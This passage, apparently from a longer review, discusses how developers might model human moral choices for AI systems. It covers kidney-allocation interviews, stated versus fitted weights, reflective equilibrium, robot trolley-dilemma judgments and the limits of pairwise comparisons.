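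### How people explain their kidney decisions

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which facts about a patient should count, chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained why, and gave their views on using AI. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' repeat study, where many people had changed their answers. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

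Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature non-linearly. Three, for example, cared only whether a patient had any dependants. In hard cases, some people decided by the single most important feature, while others gave each patient points and compared the totals. Cousins and colleagues took the rules for their five simulated people from these accounts. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments.

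People also gave different reasons for caring about the same feature. Some counted years on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, and others thought people who had waited longest deserved their turn. If a hospital found a better measure of urgency, the first group might want to drop waiting time, but the second would not. A developer can't tell which group a person belongs to from a correct weight on waiting time.

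Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 urged caution. One worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank patients by different priorities. That concern is a reason to model how people decide as well as what they choose. But a few participants hoped that AI would be more objective than they were, since being a parent, for instance, might bias them towards patients with dependants. A faithful model of these people would reproduce the bias they hoped AI would avoid.

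Keswani and colleagues had only three choices from each person, so they couldn't check whether the rules people described would predict their choices in other cases. Many participants also confused the strategy they had used with the policy they would recommend. This confusion is a problem for a descriptive model, but a developer choosing a training target may be more interested in the recommended policy.

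### Stated weights and fitted weights

In the larger study of changing kidney preferences, participants who completed all five sessions scored the influence of each of the eight features, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with the importance of each feature in models fitted to the same person's choices. The scores differed most from the models among people who gave stable answers to repeated cases. These people's choices depended on few features, but they reported that more had influenced them. Groups with more and less stable answers did not differ significantly in how well their rankings or written strategies matched their choices.

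The scoring scale may have produced some of that gap, because its strongest scores were only 3 and −3. Suppose one feature has 80% of the total importance in a person's fitted model. If the person scores it 3 and scores three minor features 1 each, it gets only 50% of the total score. Rankings avoid this problem.

If the gap is real, people may have misremembered what influenced them. Or they may have meant to consider more features but taken shortcuts after dozens of comparisons. In that case, their stated weights would be the better target, even though the fitted weights predict their choices better.

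Studies outside ethics suggest that people know a fair amount about how they weigh different factors in their choices. In Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, did worse on both measures. People therefore seem to know something about their decisions that their choices alone don't reveal. But individual accuracy ranged from near perfect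 to worse than chance, and none of the measured traits reliably predicted it.

The results are less encouraging for choices between schools. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found average correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 between stated and fitted weights, and the two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16–21% of decisions. Measurement error explains part of the gap, because even simulated people with perfect self-knowledge reached a correlation of only 0.79 in the first study.

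The correlations in the two papers also measure different things. Morris and colleagues compared nine weights within one person, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer compared different people's weights for the same attribute. Someone may know that plot matters more to them than cinematography without knowing whether they care about plot more than other people do. Neither paper covers moral choices, where people may also be unwilling to admit that something like a criminal record influenced them.

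### Asking people to approve the model

A developer can show people their fitted weights and invite corrections, instead of asking them to describe their own weights. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people, who each made 20 choices between actions in everyday moral dilemmas. After each choice, two of the three groups saw three statements about the values it implied. One group could accept or delete each statement, and the other could change its strength. Adding this feedback to the model raised its accuracy on held-out choices by 4.5 percentage points in the first group and 2.3 in the second. Participants also preferred the profiles that used their feedback.

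In a parallel study of films, accepting or deleting statements did not improve accuracy, which fell by an insignificant 0.7 points, but people clearly preferred the profile that used their feedback. They may have liked it because it repeated what they had just said about themselves. The comparison is imperfect because Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy with settings chosen after the experiment, while participants had judged profiles made with the original settings. Even so, the result suggests that people's approval of a profile is poor evidence that it predicts their choices.

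People may even approve a profile that is wrong about their moral views. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse some of the answers people had just given on a paper survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

A developer could guard against this with decoys. Each person would see their own fitted profile, a stranger's profile, and a copy of their own with one important weight reversed, all unlabelled. If people approved the decoys about as often as their own profile, their approval would mean little.

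### Revising principles and judgments together

Approval of a profile also doesn't show that the values in it are good ones. Moral philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium to examine values, comparing general principles with judgments about particular cases and revising one or the other when they conflict. Awad and colleagues propose a computational version. Researchers write the principles as code or mathematical models, and measure the judgments in representative samples of experts and the public. They then proceed as follows:

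1. Apply the formal principles to test cases, including real, simulated and extreme ones.
2. Compare the results with people's judgments, using measures such as accuracy and bias.
3. Where the two conflict, decide through collective reflection whether to revise the principle or the judgment.
4. Repeat with new cases until principles and judgments agree.

In the kidney example, an algorithm gives priority to patients in better general health. Tests on patient data show that lower-income patients get lower priority because they are more likely to have other illnesses. The researchers adjust the algorithm, try to state the principle behind their objection, and test again. Testing only how well the algorithm predicts the public's choices might never prompt this revision, since the original could predict them perfectly.

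Because both judgments and principles can be revised, researchers could always make them agree by discarding awkward judgments or adding an exception to the principles for each one. Such agreement would be as uninformative as a good fit from a model that can fit any data. Awad and colleagues also largely leave open who decides whether a system's behaviour is acceptable.

The method would be a stronger test if researchers said in advance what would count as failure. They could keep some cases out of the revision process and count it as a failure if well-informed people rejected the principle's verdicts on those cases. They could also give two similar panels different starting cases. If the panels ended up with rules that favoured different patients, the starting cases would have influenced the result, and researchers could not claim that either rule is what people in general endorse on reflection.

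### Different standards for humans, robots and engineers

People's judgments also depend on whose action they are judging. In *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), 1,002 US adults read about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. All four will die unless someone diverts the train to a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions of the story and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

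| Whose action participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman diverting the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot diverting it | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

On both questions, the four versions differed significantly overall, but the repairman and the plain robot did not differ significantly from each other. The largest gap was between the plain robot and the engineers on what should happen (13.4 points, p = 0.001). On that question, the gap between the repairman and the engineers was 7.8 points and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). The evidence that mentioning engineers changes how people judge a robot is therefore stronger than the evidence that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than a human at the scene.

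A majority favoured diverting the train in every version, so a system that followed the majority would divert it whichever version its developer used. The choice of version would matter more if the developer inferred values from the percentages. Under the logistic rule, 78.7% support implies a score difference of 1.31, and 65.3% implies 0.63.

This complicates the use of human choice as a benchmark. A survey may ask what a person or a machine should do, but a developer who trains a system on the answers is in the engineers' position. Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the stricter judgments. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to letting a machine make such decisions at all. If they object to the rule, developers could ask them to judge whole policies, but a more accurate model of their choices will not help if they object to a machine making the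 decision.

The experiment used only one dilemma, and participants were not told whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data. People might judge a developer differently for training a system on survey answers. The pattern may also differ for kidney allocation. Chen and Xie cite research by Kneer and Viehoff on sharing scarce resources, in which people more often said that fairness should come before total benefit when an AI system was deciding than when a human was.

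A record of choices would also miss some participants' reservations. Of the 715 who said the train should be diverted, 89 also said diverting it was impermissible.

### Using descriptive models to correct for error

A developer who rejects people's raw choices as a target still needs evidence about what people value, and a descriptive model can provide it. Awad and colleagues describe a way to do this for kidney allocation. Researchers ask the public which features are relevant and have people choose between patients, as Freedman and colleagues did. They then adjust the system using experiments on what unbiased people would choose. They can also correct ignorance directly, for example by telling participants how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves.

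Removing a bias often requires an accurate model of it. Suppose the doctors in a set of hospital records favoured thinner patients, who also tended to gain more years of life from a transplant. If a developer left obesity out of the model, the fitted weight on years gained would probably be too high, because years gained would partly stand in for thinness. The developer would do better to include obesity when fitting the model, then set its weight to zero when the system makes decisions. This works only if the model has roughly the right form and the data can separate the two features, so developers still need the earlier tests.

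People's choices alone cannot show which influences on them are biases, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued. Some of the people interviewed about kidney allocation took obesity into account because they thought it affected the outcome of surgery, while others worried it was unfair to penalise patients for something beyond their control. A model that ignored obesity to satisfy the second group would override the first group's view.

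### Norms that single choices cannot reveal

Another response to the objection is to target the norms that people endorse on reflection instead of their predicted choices. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formal reason for this that concerns norms about a whole pattern of decisions.

Suppose someone wants half of all kidneys to go to older patients. Two kidneys are available, and each could go to an older or a younger patient. Let the value of the overall result be −(share going to older patients − 0.5)², so that an even split scores 0 and anything else scores −0.25. The value of giving this kidney to the older patient then depends on who gets the other one:

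| The other kidney goes to | Value if this one goes to the older patient | Value if it goes to the younger patient | Advantage of choosing the older patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A younger patient | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| An older patient | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

A survey question about one kidney doesn't mention the other. If the person averages over both possibilities, the advantages cancel out and they have no preference. A model that gives each patient a probability of 50% would then describe their answers perfectly. A system that used the model could give every kidney to younger patients without contradicting any of those answers, although the person would strongly object to the result. Flanigan and Si prove that researchers can't detect norms of this extreme kind from case-by-case comparisons, even if they know that people might hold them.

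Forced choices also don't record whether someone was undecided, as the skip-button experiments showed, or why. People may be undecided because they have strong reasons on both sides, as when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers, or because they have hardly any reason either way, as when choosing whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their values.

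They propose asking people for their priorities directly and interpreting their choices in light of those priorities. This requires someone to turn words into formulas, and their paper leaves open how to do that. "Save as many people as possible", for example, could be a strict rule or a goal to meet as often as possible, and the person who said it may not know which they mean. Most people in the kidney interviews liked the idea of weighting features but could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

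A developer could therefore use the norms people endorse to exclude some features and limit the overall pattern of decisions, and use people's choices to estimate the remaining trade-offs. To test the result, the developer could simulate a year of kidney allocations under this system and another under a model based on their choices alone. People could then compare who received kidneys in each, without knowing which system was which, and say which policy they would want a hospital to adopt.
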